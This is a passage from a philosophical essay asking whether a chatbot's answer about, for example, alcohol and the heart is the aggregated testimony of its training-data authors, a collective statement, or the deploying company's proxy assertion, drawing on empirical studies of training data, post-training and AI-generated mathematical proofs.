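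Experiments confirm that frequency has this kind of effect, within limits. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared with both a correct and an incorrect solution. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models divided their probability almost evenly between the two. This held for models with up to three billion parameters. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons, and when 80 per cent did, the figure rose to 90 per cent.

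Unrelated errors had less influence than their numbers would suggest. When each wrong solution contained a random mistake, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, instead of the 50 per cent that simple counting would give. With four differently mistaken solutions for every correct one, the correct solution got 36 per cent instead of 20. Krestnikov found that the effect depended on whether the model could learn to predict the errors, though the reason is still unclear. These were small models doing mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones. If the same holds for health advice, a thousand unrelated mistakes about alcohol would influence an answer less than a thousand repetitions of the same mistake.

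*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a related experiment on models that had already been pretrained. Each run gave a model 4,000 further sentences and varied only how often a cue appeared with each of two candidate answers. In all nine combinations of model and random starting point, the model's later preference shifted towards the candidate that had appeared with the cue more often. So the source authors' words do affect what a model says, and so does how often those words appear.

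### Votes for texts, not for people

A poll counts each respondent once, but a model's training data can include many copies of one author's text. Suppose that one author's article claiming a benefit from wine appears on 50 websites, while 40 researchers each write their own article denying it. Authors reject the claim 40 to 1, but if the developers leave all 90 texts in the data, simple counting gives it a probability of 50/90, or about 56 per cent. A system that always chooses the likelier answer would then repeat the claim every time.

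Such copying is common. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in a standard collection of web text. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this repetition as a power law, in which a small part of the data recurs very often and most of it hardly at all. Lee and colleagues also found that models trained on such data copied more than one per cent of their unprompted output word for word from it.

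Developers can remove the copies. In the example, perfect removal would cut the wine article's share from 56 per cent to 1/41, or about 2 per cent. When Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, their models reproduced memorised text ten times less often. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that removal helped only with sequences that had occurred up to about 100 times, possibly because the filter missed near-copies of the more frequent ones. These experiments measured word-for-word recall, not how strongly a model favours a claim, but they show that some repetition can remain after developers try to remove it.

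No filter for copies would catch 50 journalists' rewrites of the same press release. A summativist might say the sum should include all 50, since each journalist told readers the same thing. That reply is fair if the answer is only supposed to report what people say, but poor if the reader wants to know how many people investigated.

The count also gives a person who writes a thousand posts about wine far more influence than one who writes a single post, and gives none to people who never publish. An article that debunks the claim "wine protects the heart" also contains those words, and prediction training rewards the model for predicting them there. A good model can learn that they mean something different after "It is a myth that", but it learns from strings of words, many of which nobody ever asserted, such as quotations, jokes and dialogue from novels.

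A text's style also affects its weight. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned faster from formal texts with few spelling mistakes, and favoured the claims in those texts when training texts contradicted one another. Larger models showed a clearer preference. Li and colleagues traced the preference to features that mark a text as consistent with the majority of the data, and they could create or erase preferences by changing how consistent a given kind of text was with that majority. A polished advertisement for wine might therefore count for more than a nurse's misspelt forum post, regardless of which is the better source.

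The summative reading is compatible with all of this, because a sum can be weighted. But "what a lot of people say" describes that sum only loosely. An answer reflects how often, and in what style, texts contain certain words, and developers change the weighting again when they deliberately repeat the texts they consider best.

### Comparing models with people

If a language model's answers add up what many people say, they should resemble people's answers. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested this with 4,407 short statements, such as "A grain of sand is very small" and "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They recruited 2,046 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each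 one and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 models the same two questions.

They first treated each model as one more respondent and scored it on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted what the majority thought. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5 per cent of participants.

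The second comparison bears more directly on the summative reading. Here Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as an aggregator of human opinion and read its probabilities as the votes of an imaginary population. If a model says yes with a probability of 0.7, then 70 per cent of that population agrees. They gave every statement a score for how far it was common sense within a population:

$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}, \qquad c = 2\,|d - 0.5|$$

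Here *d* is the share who agree with the statement, *c* measures how close the group is to unanimity, and *a* is the share who correctly predict the majority view. Of the people who saw "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86 per cent agreed and 95 per cent expected others to agree, so the statement scored 83 per cent. In the population that GPT-3.5 generated, 95 per cent agreed but only 40 per cent expected others to, so it scored 60 per cent.

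Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.) For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the human sample into two random halves, whose scores correlated at 0.60 on average. This comparison favors the models, because each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement, few enough for the halves to differ by chance. Newer models did not always do better. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-4o.

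This is weak support for the idea that a chatbot's probabilities reproduce the distribution of human opinion. But it is less damaging to the summative reading than it looks, because American Mechanical Turk workers are not the people whose writing the models learned from. A perfect summary of everything written in English might differ from the workers' opinions because the writers' opinions differ from theirs. People also seldom write down what everyone finds obvious. A direct test would count the claims in a model's training data and compare the counts with the model's answers. This is possible in principle for a model like Olmo 3, whose developers released the data.

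All the models in the study had also been through post-training, and many gave answers with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues ran them at a temperature of 1, so the sampling did not cause these extreme probabilities. They suspect that post-training did, by teaching the models to settle on a single answer that earns a high reward.

### Whose opinions survive post-training

Earlier work had supported the same conclusion. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

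Human feedback had also changed whose opinions the models resembled. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. That roughly matched what OpenAI had published about the workers who rated answers for an earlier model, though Santurkar and colleagues warn that they could not check who had rated answers for the models they studied. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single option, and its answers showed more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden. Lowering the temperature alone would turn a 70/30 split into 99/1 only at a setting of about 0.18. Post-training had apparently built similar sharpening into the model itself.

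Newer models show the same loss of variety, but they still contain the information about people's opinions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave 59 of Pew's questions about the economy to three base models and the post-trained version of each. In one task the model answered many times as a member of the public, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other it estimated directly what percentage of people chose each option. The table gives the average error, measured by how far probability would have to move along the ordered options to match the survey.

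| | Adding up answers: base | Adding up answers: post-trained | Direct estimate: base | Direct estimate: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Giving every option the same percentage would produce an error of 0.582. When the researchers added up individual answers, all the base models had a lower error than that, but two of the three post-trained models had a higher one. The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' answers, and raising the temperature did not fix this. They also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twofold. Yet two of them estimated public opinion clearly better than their base versions did, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers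 tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.267.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same "knowledge-to-simulation gap" in earlier research: models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but could not answer as a sample of its members would. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of people in 66 countries and regions, once by answering the questions and once by stating percentages. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37 per cent of the questions. The stated percentages were much closer to the real spread of opinion, while the answers clustered on one or two options.

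A close match can be misleading, however. One model's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in almost any other country, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that divides its percentages evenly will match them even if it knows nothing about Mongolia.

If a reader asks a chatbot whether moderate drinking is good for the heart, the answer may be a poor guide to how many people agree with it. A reader who wants to know what people think about alcohol should therefore ask that directly. The chatbot will then give an estimate of opinion, which may be quite good. But the estimate is a claim about the source authors or the public, just as a pollster's report is a claim about voters. It is not those people's own claim about the heart, so someone else would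 have to vouch for it.

### Is post-training like weighting a survey?

Opponents of the summative reading can point to this evidence and say that post-training selects some voices and silences others, so the result is no longer a sum. Its defenders can reply that every serious survey weights its respondents. Santurkar and colleagues write the human side of their comparison as

$$D(q) = \sum_h w_h F(h,q), \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1$$

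where *F*(*h*, *q*) is the answer that person *h* gave to question *q*, and $w_h$ is the weight of that person. Suppose that people over 65 make up 20 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of a sample, and that 20 per cent of them think light drinking is healthy, against 60 per cent of everyone else. The raw result is 56 per cent. A pollster who doubles the older group's share, and reduces the others' to match, gets 52 per cent. The weighted figure is the better summary of what the population thinks. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, uses survey weights for the same reason.

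The reply shows that unequal weights do not disqualify a sum, but it does not cover post-training. A pollster weights respondents by who they are, not by what they answered, and giving extra weight to everybody who answered "yes" would be rigging the poll. Preference training works directly on the answers, since raters choose between two of them. Suppose that a base model starts from an accurate count, giving "does" 0.7 and "lowers" 0.3, and that raters like good news about wine enough that training multiplies the weight of "lowers" by four. The weights are now 0.7 and 1.2, so the minority view has 63 per cent of the probability.

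Raters may have better reasons than a liking for good news. If they know that the older studies had flaws, they may move the answer towards the authors who know most, and Hill's standard of truth does mention people who know. A summative account need not count every member, so its defender can say that a chatbot's answer reports what well-informed authors say. But the defender must be able to specify which authors those are, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the weights are right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of "distributional pluralism", under which a model should give each answer about as often as people in a declared reference group do.

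D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined training from human feedback as a form of survey research, using OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They found that it falls short of survey research standards for defining a population and for combining and interpreting responses. Companies tell raters in advance what a good answer looks like, then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. Companies also disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose views the result represents. Better disclosure could fix this, and a company could in principle recruit its raters as carefully as Pew recruits its respondents.

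Even then, the raters would be answering a different question from the source authors. A cardiologist who writes that wine does not protect the heart is making a claim about the heart, while a rater who prefers the more cautious of two answers is judging the answers and may have no opinion about the heart. Her preference can change which of the cardiologists' claims a reader sees, but it does not add another claim about the heart.

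## The view that an answer is a collective statement no single author made

A chatbot can give an answer that none of its source authors gave. Suppose one training text lists the ingredients of a little-known cold remedy, including acetaminophen (paracetamol), and another warns heavy drinkers that acetaminophen can damage the liver. If a heavy drinker asks about the remedy, the model may warn against it. A summative account treats a group's testimony as the sum of its members' testimony, so it can't cover this warning, which nobody wrote. A non-summative account allows a group to testify to something that no member believes or has said, but it still requires a group, and people who wrote two unrelated web pages don't seem much like a group.

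### Whether the source authors form a group

The 1956 radiation panel, Tollefsen's paradigm case, shows what such a group needs. Its members shared an aim and a way of making decisions, and none objected to being represented by the report. By publishing it, the panel gave readers its assurance.

People who wrote about alcohol had different aims. A cardiologist was reporting a trial, a wine merchant was selling wine, and a novelist was describing a drunk character. Many of them did want to inform readers, but people who merely happen to share an aim are not a group. DuVall (2026) explains why in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, which discusses when a group can understand something that its members do not. On an account DuVall takes from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, the members must share a goal, depend on one another to reach it, and be aware of both facts, but they need not trust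 one another. In one of DuVall's examples, four students who have never spoken to one another each learn a part in a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the performance succeeds.

Without the requirement of awareness, far too many collections of people would count as groups. DuVall and Descartes both want to advance the theory of knowledge. DuVall depends on what Descartes began, and Descartes depended on later philosophers to continue it, but they do not understand anything as a group. DuVall is writing about understanding, but the requirement seems to apply to testimony too, since people can hardly give their word together without knowing it. Most source authors have roughly the same relation to one another as DuVall has to Descartes.

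The panel's members knew what they were voting on, but the cardiologist did not submit her article to any procedure, and the developers who ran the training chose its rules without asking her. This counts against a defense one might offer, that training is the source authors' way of deciding because it turns many texts into one set of probabilities. Training also fails to produce the "steady mind" that Tollefsen requires, since two readers who ask the same question can get opposite answers. The developer can fix this by setting the temperature to zero, but the consistency then comes from the developer rather than from the source authors.

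The source authors have not agreed to let the model speak for them either. People who don't know that a model has learned from their work cannot object, so their silence does not count as consent. Some site owners block the crawlers that collect training text, but this shows only that they object to the copying. The cardiologist, who is as much a source author as the merchant, wrote an article denying that wine protects the heart. She would object more clearly to the model speaking for her if she saw a chatbot claim that it does. The geneticists also disagreed with one another, but they had all worked on the wording.

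Each source author gave an assurance, but only to their own readers and about their own claims. The authors have not coordinated with one another or authorised the model as their spokesperson, so on Lackey's account of group assertion, they have not asserted anything as a group.

Wikipedia does better on most of these points. Its editors set out to write an encyclopedia, and they settle disputes on discussion pages under rules that they can also debate. Anyone who saves an edit accepts that others may rewrite it, and can return to contest the changes. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, Tollefsen treats group testimony as a paradigm of "collective epistemic agency", a group's capacity to act as a knower. Editors who argue over a sentence about alcohol and eventually stop changing it are at least doing something together. Wikipedia is weakest on assurance, because it states in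 its general disclaimer that it does not guarantee the validity of its articles.

Some source authors are groups. If a chatbot repeats a heart association's advice on drinking, the association has testified and the reader gets its testimony second-hand. That does not make the association, the merchant and the novelist a larger group that has also testified.

Perhaps the group should include the model. DuVall considers a software team of three people who use a language model to write their Java code because the company has laid off its Java expert. The product works. DuVall grants that the model depends on the others and may have a goal in some minimal sense, but denies that it is aware of either, because a language model has no sense of self and no conscious experience. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would reply that a model can represent its own limits and keep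 track of what others have told it, and that group membership requires no further awareness. Whoever is right, the source authors fail DuVall's test, because they are not aware of the supposed group either.

### The model and the spokesperson

Lackey's deflationary account avoids most of these difficulties, because it explains what people learn from a group's statement without assuming that the group has a mind. Sam, the UN Population Commission spokesperson in her example, combined an old birth rate with a new one, much as the model combined the ingredient list with the warning about the liver.

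Philosophers have often pictured testimony as a bucket brigade, in which speakers can pass on only knowledge they already have. In her interview with Marshall, Lackey rejects this picture, which she has to do if anyone is to learn from Sam. Nobody had the warning about the cold remedy before the model produced it, but a heavy drinker could apparently learn from the warning if the model reliably makes such connections.

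But Sam has some advantages over the model. The commission's members send in figures for Sam to use, and Lackey points out that a group's structure can give its members duties to share information that they would not have as individuals. A member who withholds a corrected birth rate breaks such a duty. A manufacturer who removes acetaminophen from the remedy has no duty to tell whoever wrote the old ingredient list, so the model may keep giving the warning for years. Sam is also allowed to draw only simple inferences, and can tell anyone who asks which two figures each one came from. A model that answers from its weights has no such limit on what it combines, and often cannot identify the texts it drew on.

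Readers also have a harder time telling whose record matters. Even with Sam, a reader could wonder whether to rely on the post's record or Sam's own. A company may replace its model every few months, so the reader has to decide whether the old model's record applies to the new one. A model that is excellent at recalling facts may also be poor at combining them.

Lackey holds that good reasons for trusting a source are not enough to justify believing what it says. She imagines someone whose highly reliable friend recommends a third person as an authority on wild birds. That person is in fact incompetent and says purely out of wishful thinking that albatrosses have the largest wingspan. The claim is true and the hearer had excellent reasons to accept it, but Lackey denies that the hearer's belief is justified. Likewise, a drinker whose doctor recommends a chatbot has a good reason to trust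 it, but the drinker's belief is not justified if the chatbot's warning was a lucky guess.

Once only reliability matters, very little about the answer's testimony is still collective. Suppose a single chemist had written both the ingredient list and the warning about the liver. If the model's statement were just as reliable, Lackey's account would give the same verdict on whether to believe it. The number of authors and their relations to one another still help make an answer reliable or unreliable, and a reader who knows that the warning combines two claims can check each of them. But "collective" then describes where the information came from and no longer identifies anyone who is telling the reader something. Lackey can at least add that the Population Commission made its assertion as a group, whereas no group made the model's warning, even if the warning is reliable.

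### Joining facts and inferring new ones

A standard test of whether models can combine facts uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model is not allowed to write out any reasoning, so it has to combine the facts internally. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that when models learned two invented facts separately in fine-tuning, they recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance at combining them. They succeeded when one of the two facts was real.

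When a test uses real facts, some author may already have connected them, and the model could simply remember the connection. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models still joined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. They did far better when they could write out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a later test without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of questions that joined two facts and 34 per cent of those that joined three. So models do sometimes produce answers that no source contains, and their success depends heavily on the kind of fact involved.

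A reader can believe such an answer without relying on the model's track record. The reader can rely on a biographer for Tesla's age and a chemist for the element's number, then combine the two. The model's answer is then needed only to identify which two facts to look up. The same check works for the cold remedy, as long as the ingredient list is current.

In other cases the answer has to be inferred from many statements rather than looked up as a pair of facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five cities with code names such as "City 50337". The statements gave each city's approximate distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none of them identified it. The model then named the right city 56 per cent of the time, without written reasoning. It also gave 57 per cent of its probability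 to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the cities during training.

Another of their experiments trained models on the results of individual coin flips. One coin came up heads 70 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. No single flip shows which coin is which, and even a fair number of flips can mislead. With 122 flips, the typical chance error in the share of heads is about

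$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{122}} \approx 0.039$$

or four percentage points. Somebody who guessed "80 per cent" whenever more than 75 per cent of the flips were heads would therefore still be wrong about one time in ten. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that a model would need at least that many flips to tell the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but models trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the other. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

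These models are old and were unreliable with more complicated patterns, and the researchers built the data for the purpose. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe behaviour that they had learned only from examples. But the coin experiment is enough to show that not every answer is a sum of what people said. If a hundred people each report one flip, "this coin is biased towards heads" is a conclusion from their reports, but none of them has asserted it or has the evidence for it.

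Their word still supports the conclusion, because the conclusion is only as good as their reports. But the reader also needs a reason to think that somebody has drawn it correctly. Anyone who has the flips can count them, and anyone who has the distances can find Paris on a map. A user who sees only the model's answer can do neither and has to rely on the model's record. Being right 56 per cent of the time is impressive for the experiment, but it doesn't give the user much to rely on.

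### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of answers that no human had given, though people have sometimes announced them too soon. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash in October 2025, when OpenAI staff promoted supposed mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This literature search was useful, but the mathematicians were the ones who deserved belief.

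The results of 2026 were new, and the kinds of evidence supporting them differed. In February, OpenAI's models attempted ten research problems that leading mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, based on expert feedback, at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Readers outside those specialisms had to rely on the experts' judgment.

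In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the solutions using about $2,000 worth of computing, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. An author who skips a step must mark the gap with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs contained no such gaps.

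The kernel's result does not depend on anyone's reputation, whether the source authors' or the model's. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) says that trust moves from the model to the kernel and that one human task remains. Someone must read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the problem that mathematicians wanted to solve, since the kernel would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Most readers cannot do this and will take a mathematician's word for it. But the mathematician is vouching for the meaning of a short statement rather than for hundreds of pages of argument, and anyone with a computer can repeat the rest of the check.

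The October release was much larger and more mixed. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company itself warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Less than a day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those withdrawals don't establish an error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). A reader should therefore believe the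 formally proved results because of the proofs. For the others, the reader needs to follow the argument, find an expert who has done so, or rely on the model's record.

A model's new theorem is better described as collective knowledge than as aggregated human testimony. The model learned its definitions, methods and earlier theorems from human authors, but a mathematician also learns these from teachers and books, and nobody calls her theorem the testimony of her teachers. A machine-checked proof that no human has yet read resembles the forgotten article by Dr N, an example the philosopher Alexander Bird introduced in *Social Knowing* (2010). The support for the result exists and the community has access to it, even if no person knows the result.

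DuVall compares language models to a chauffeur in a story about the physicist Max Planck. The chauffeur had heard Planck's lecture so often that he could give it himself, and he did, until a listener asked a difficult question. DuVall argues that a model is this chauffeur many times over and has memorised the questions and answers as well. DuVall concludes that the model understands nothing, and so cannot contribute to a group's understanding if a group understands something only when all or most of its members do. The new proofs make this comparison hard to maintain, since the model could not have memorised an answer that nobody had given. DuVall may still be right that the model doesn't understand its proofs, but showing this would need a different argument.

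Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues more generally that models only pass on what people have already justified. Hila borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge", which comes from a reliable process, and "reflective knowledge", which also requires reasons for thinking the belief well founded. Hila grants models something like animal knowledge. But people control the data that models learn from, and Hila thinks that models cannot evaluate evidence or examine the reasons for what they have learned. A model is therefore only as good as its data, and a person has to validate any new hypothesis it generates. People also rely on what others have justified, as commuters do when they cross a bridge without knowing any engineering. This works because engineers have examined the reasons behind their standards, and Hila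 fears that people will do less of this work if they leave it to machines.

The August proofs do not fit this view well. Nobody had justified those results before, and the model wrote the justification itself. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for results that pass a check, so training can depend partly on whether the mathematics is correct, not only on what people have written. Hila could reply that the kernel is just another reliable process, and that nobody has reflective knowledge of a theorem until somebody understands its proof. That may be true of understanding, but a reader can have an excellent reason to believe a theorem long before anyone understands why it is true.

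There is no kernel for claims about alcohol and the heart. Suppose a model is trained on a million posts by drinkers, and its answer to a reader is that red wine often causes palpitations in people who take a certain drug, a pattern no author had noticed. The answer could be right. But people who have palpitations are more likely to post than people who don't, and nobody can retrieve the posts from the model to count them. Hila's demand for human validation is reasonable here. Somebody has to run a study, and the reader can then decide whether to take that person's word.

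## The view that an answer is the statement of the company behind it

A company that puts a chatbot on its website and invites the public to ask it questions comes much closer to appointing a spokesperson than the source authors, who never appointed anyone to speak for them. If the chatbot's answer about alcohol is the company's own statement, readers are taking the company's word for it, and they know whom to blame if it is wrong.

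Philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which one party, the principal, asserts something through another, the proxy. Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* starts from a 2017 case in which Kevin Lewis, speaking for former president Barack Obama, denied that the Obama White House had ever ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Nobody expected Lewis to have his own evidence for the denial, and if Obama had known it was false, Obama would have been the liar.

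### What makes someone a spokesperson

In *Group Assertion*, Lackey sets three conditions for a spokesperson's words to count as the group's assertion. The spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey the claim through the content of the words, must have authority to speak for the group on that subject, and must be using that authority when speaking. If a spokesperson for the tobacco company Philip Morris tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence about smoking, he is speaking as her husband, so the company has not made that assertion.

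The authority to speak for a group can come from a vote or a contract, but a monarch may inherit it, and a protester who keeps describing the crowd's views to reporters acquires it after a few days if nobody in the crowd objects. By this standard, a company that leaves a chatbot on its website for months, knowing what customers use it for, has largely authorised the chatbot to speak for it.

On Ludwig's stricter account, a spokesperson can commit her principal only because people accept the general practice and her audience knows that the principal has chosen her. He compares her to a rook in chess, since any small object can serve as a rook, but only if both players treat it as one. Lackey objects with the case of Jane, whom a police chief appoints as spokesperson in a town so sexist that nobody will listen to her. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the police because the chief had the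 power to appoint her. Ludwig replies that the acceptance that matters comes from the much larger community that upholds the legal system behind the chief's power.

Most spokespersons also have to answer questions nobody foresaw. Lackey imagines that Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter then asks about disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson replies that smoking does not cause it. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has now asserted this. If she is right, an answer can be a company's statement even if nobody at the company has seen it.

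Ludwig is more cautious about such cases and credits the principal only with the gist of what the spokesperson says. In 2015 Marie Harf, a State Department spokeswoman, said of the plan to defeat ISIS, "I think there's a few stages here." The Obama administration asserted that its plan had stages, but not that Harf thought so. Ludwig also lets a principal disown anything that clearly contradicts what the principal told the spokesperson to convey.

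Lackey would hold a group to more of its spokesperson's statements than Ludwig would. On her account, a rogue spokesperson, who strays outside her subject or stops trying to represent the group, speaks only for herself, but a bad spokesperson, who reasons poorly or did not listen at the board meeting, still speaks for the group, even if every member protests. Suppose a wine retailer's chatbot misstates the returns policy through a simple error. If a chatbot can be a spokesperson, Lackey's account implies that the retailer made the false statement and has to retract it. On Ludwig's account, the retailer may be able to disown it.

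### Machines as proxies

Nickel (2013) applied the idea to machines in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. He divides authorship between the machine, which supplies the content, and a person or company, which bears the responsibility. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour. She chooses the brand and does the talking, but he is responsible for the purchase. A machine can likewise act as a proxy without much general intelligence. Nickel's main example was software that gives route directions. Like the father, the owner of that software knew roughly what kind of thing to expect. The owner of a chatbot that will discuss anything knows much less about what it will say.

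Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, also propose that artificial speakers act as proxies for people. In one of their cases, a police department implicitly endorses the traffic fines that its AI system issues. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that this case has a clear principal only because the department endorsed the system's output in advance. They find no such principal behind a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

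Williams and Bayne add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, and on a version of the view that Arora defends, even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions. A proxy who is free to interpret the principal's views makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, so she needs whatever mental capacities assertion requires. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to show that chatbots take part in real conversations. It matters less for deciding whose statement a traffic fine is, since the fine comes from the police department however simple the machine that printed it.

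Lackey's condition that somebody must intend to convey the claim is harder to meet. In a footnote, she considers a committee whose three members each upload a piece of information to an automated system, which combines the pieces and publishes a conclusion that no member knows about. Lackey denies that the committee has asserted the conclusion, because nobody intends to convey it. Her second reason is that, if the committee had asserted it, the committee could learn something from its own assertion. That reason seems weak, since the UN Population Commission could also learn from its spokesperson Sam that a birth rate was rising. But her first reason applies to a chatbot's answer about alcohol, because nobody at the company intended to tell this reader that light drinking does not protect the heart. A defender of the company view has to say that a general intention formed in advance is enough,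 as it seems to be for the traffic fines.

### How much the company's instructions settle

Companies form intentions in advance about how their models should behave, and they write many of them down. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec are two long examples. Together with post-training and system prompts, these documents resemble the briefing a press officer gets before a press conference.

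But the spokesperson's answer about disease X followed from the briefing Philip Morris gave, whereas no particular medical answer follows from an instruction to be honest and weigh medical evidence carefully. Two companies could give their models the same principles, and one model might tell readers that light drinking is harmless while the other warned against it. The principles make each company responsible for how its model goes about answering, but they don't make the answer itself something the company set out to say.

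More specific instructions bring a company closer to being the author of an answer. When Anthropic describes recent events in Claude's system prompt and Claude repeats the description, Anthropic is in much the same position as Obama was with Kevin Lewis. If a wine retailer writes in its system prompt that moderate drinking protects the heart, and its chatbot repeats this, the claim is the retailer's. The retailer can even be insincere through the chatbot. Nickel imagines a coffee chain that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. He thinks the directions then count as insincere because somebody designed them to be false.

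### Developer or deployer

A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is both developer and deployer. When a wine retailer builds a chatbot on another company's model, the developer shaped how the model handles medical evidence, but the retailer wrote the system prompt and put its name at the top of the page.

Green and Michel describe artificial speakers as proxies for their human creators, whereas Nickel suggests holding whoever deploys the machine responsible. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) describes a similar uncertainty about whether machines that make decisions act for individual users or for designers, distributors and regulators. Ludwig's account of spokespersons supports the view that the chatbot speaks for its deployer. The retailer's customers know that the retailer put the chatbot there to answer them, but many will never have heard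 of the developer, so they can hardly take the chatbot to be speaking for it.

The retailer's authority to speak is also limited to subjects such as wine, prices and deliveries, and perhaps does not extend to cardiology. Lackey says that if Philip Morris's spokesperson announced that the company's favourite film was *Citizen Kane*, she would be speaking for herself, because nobody authorised her to discuss films. If the chatbot has likewise gone beyond what it was authorised to discuss, its answer about the heart is not the retailer's. Unlike the spokesperson, though, a chatbot may be unable to give testimony of its own.

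Sometimes the principal is a user. If a doctor reads a chatbot's answer about alcohol, agrees with it and sends it to a patient under her own name, she is the one telling the patient, regardless of who trained the model. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) allows for this by counting some outputs as proxy assertions when people suitably authorise or adopt them.

### How courts have treated chatbots' statements

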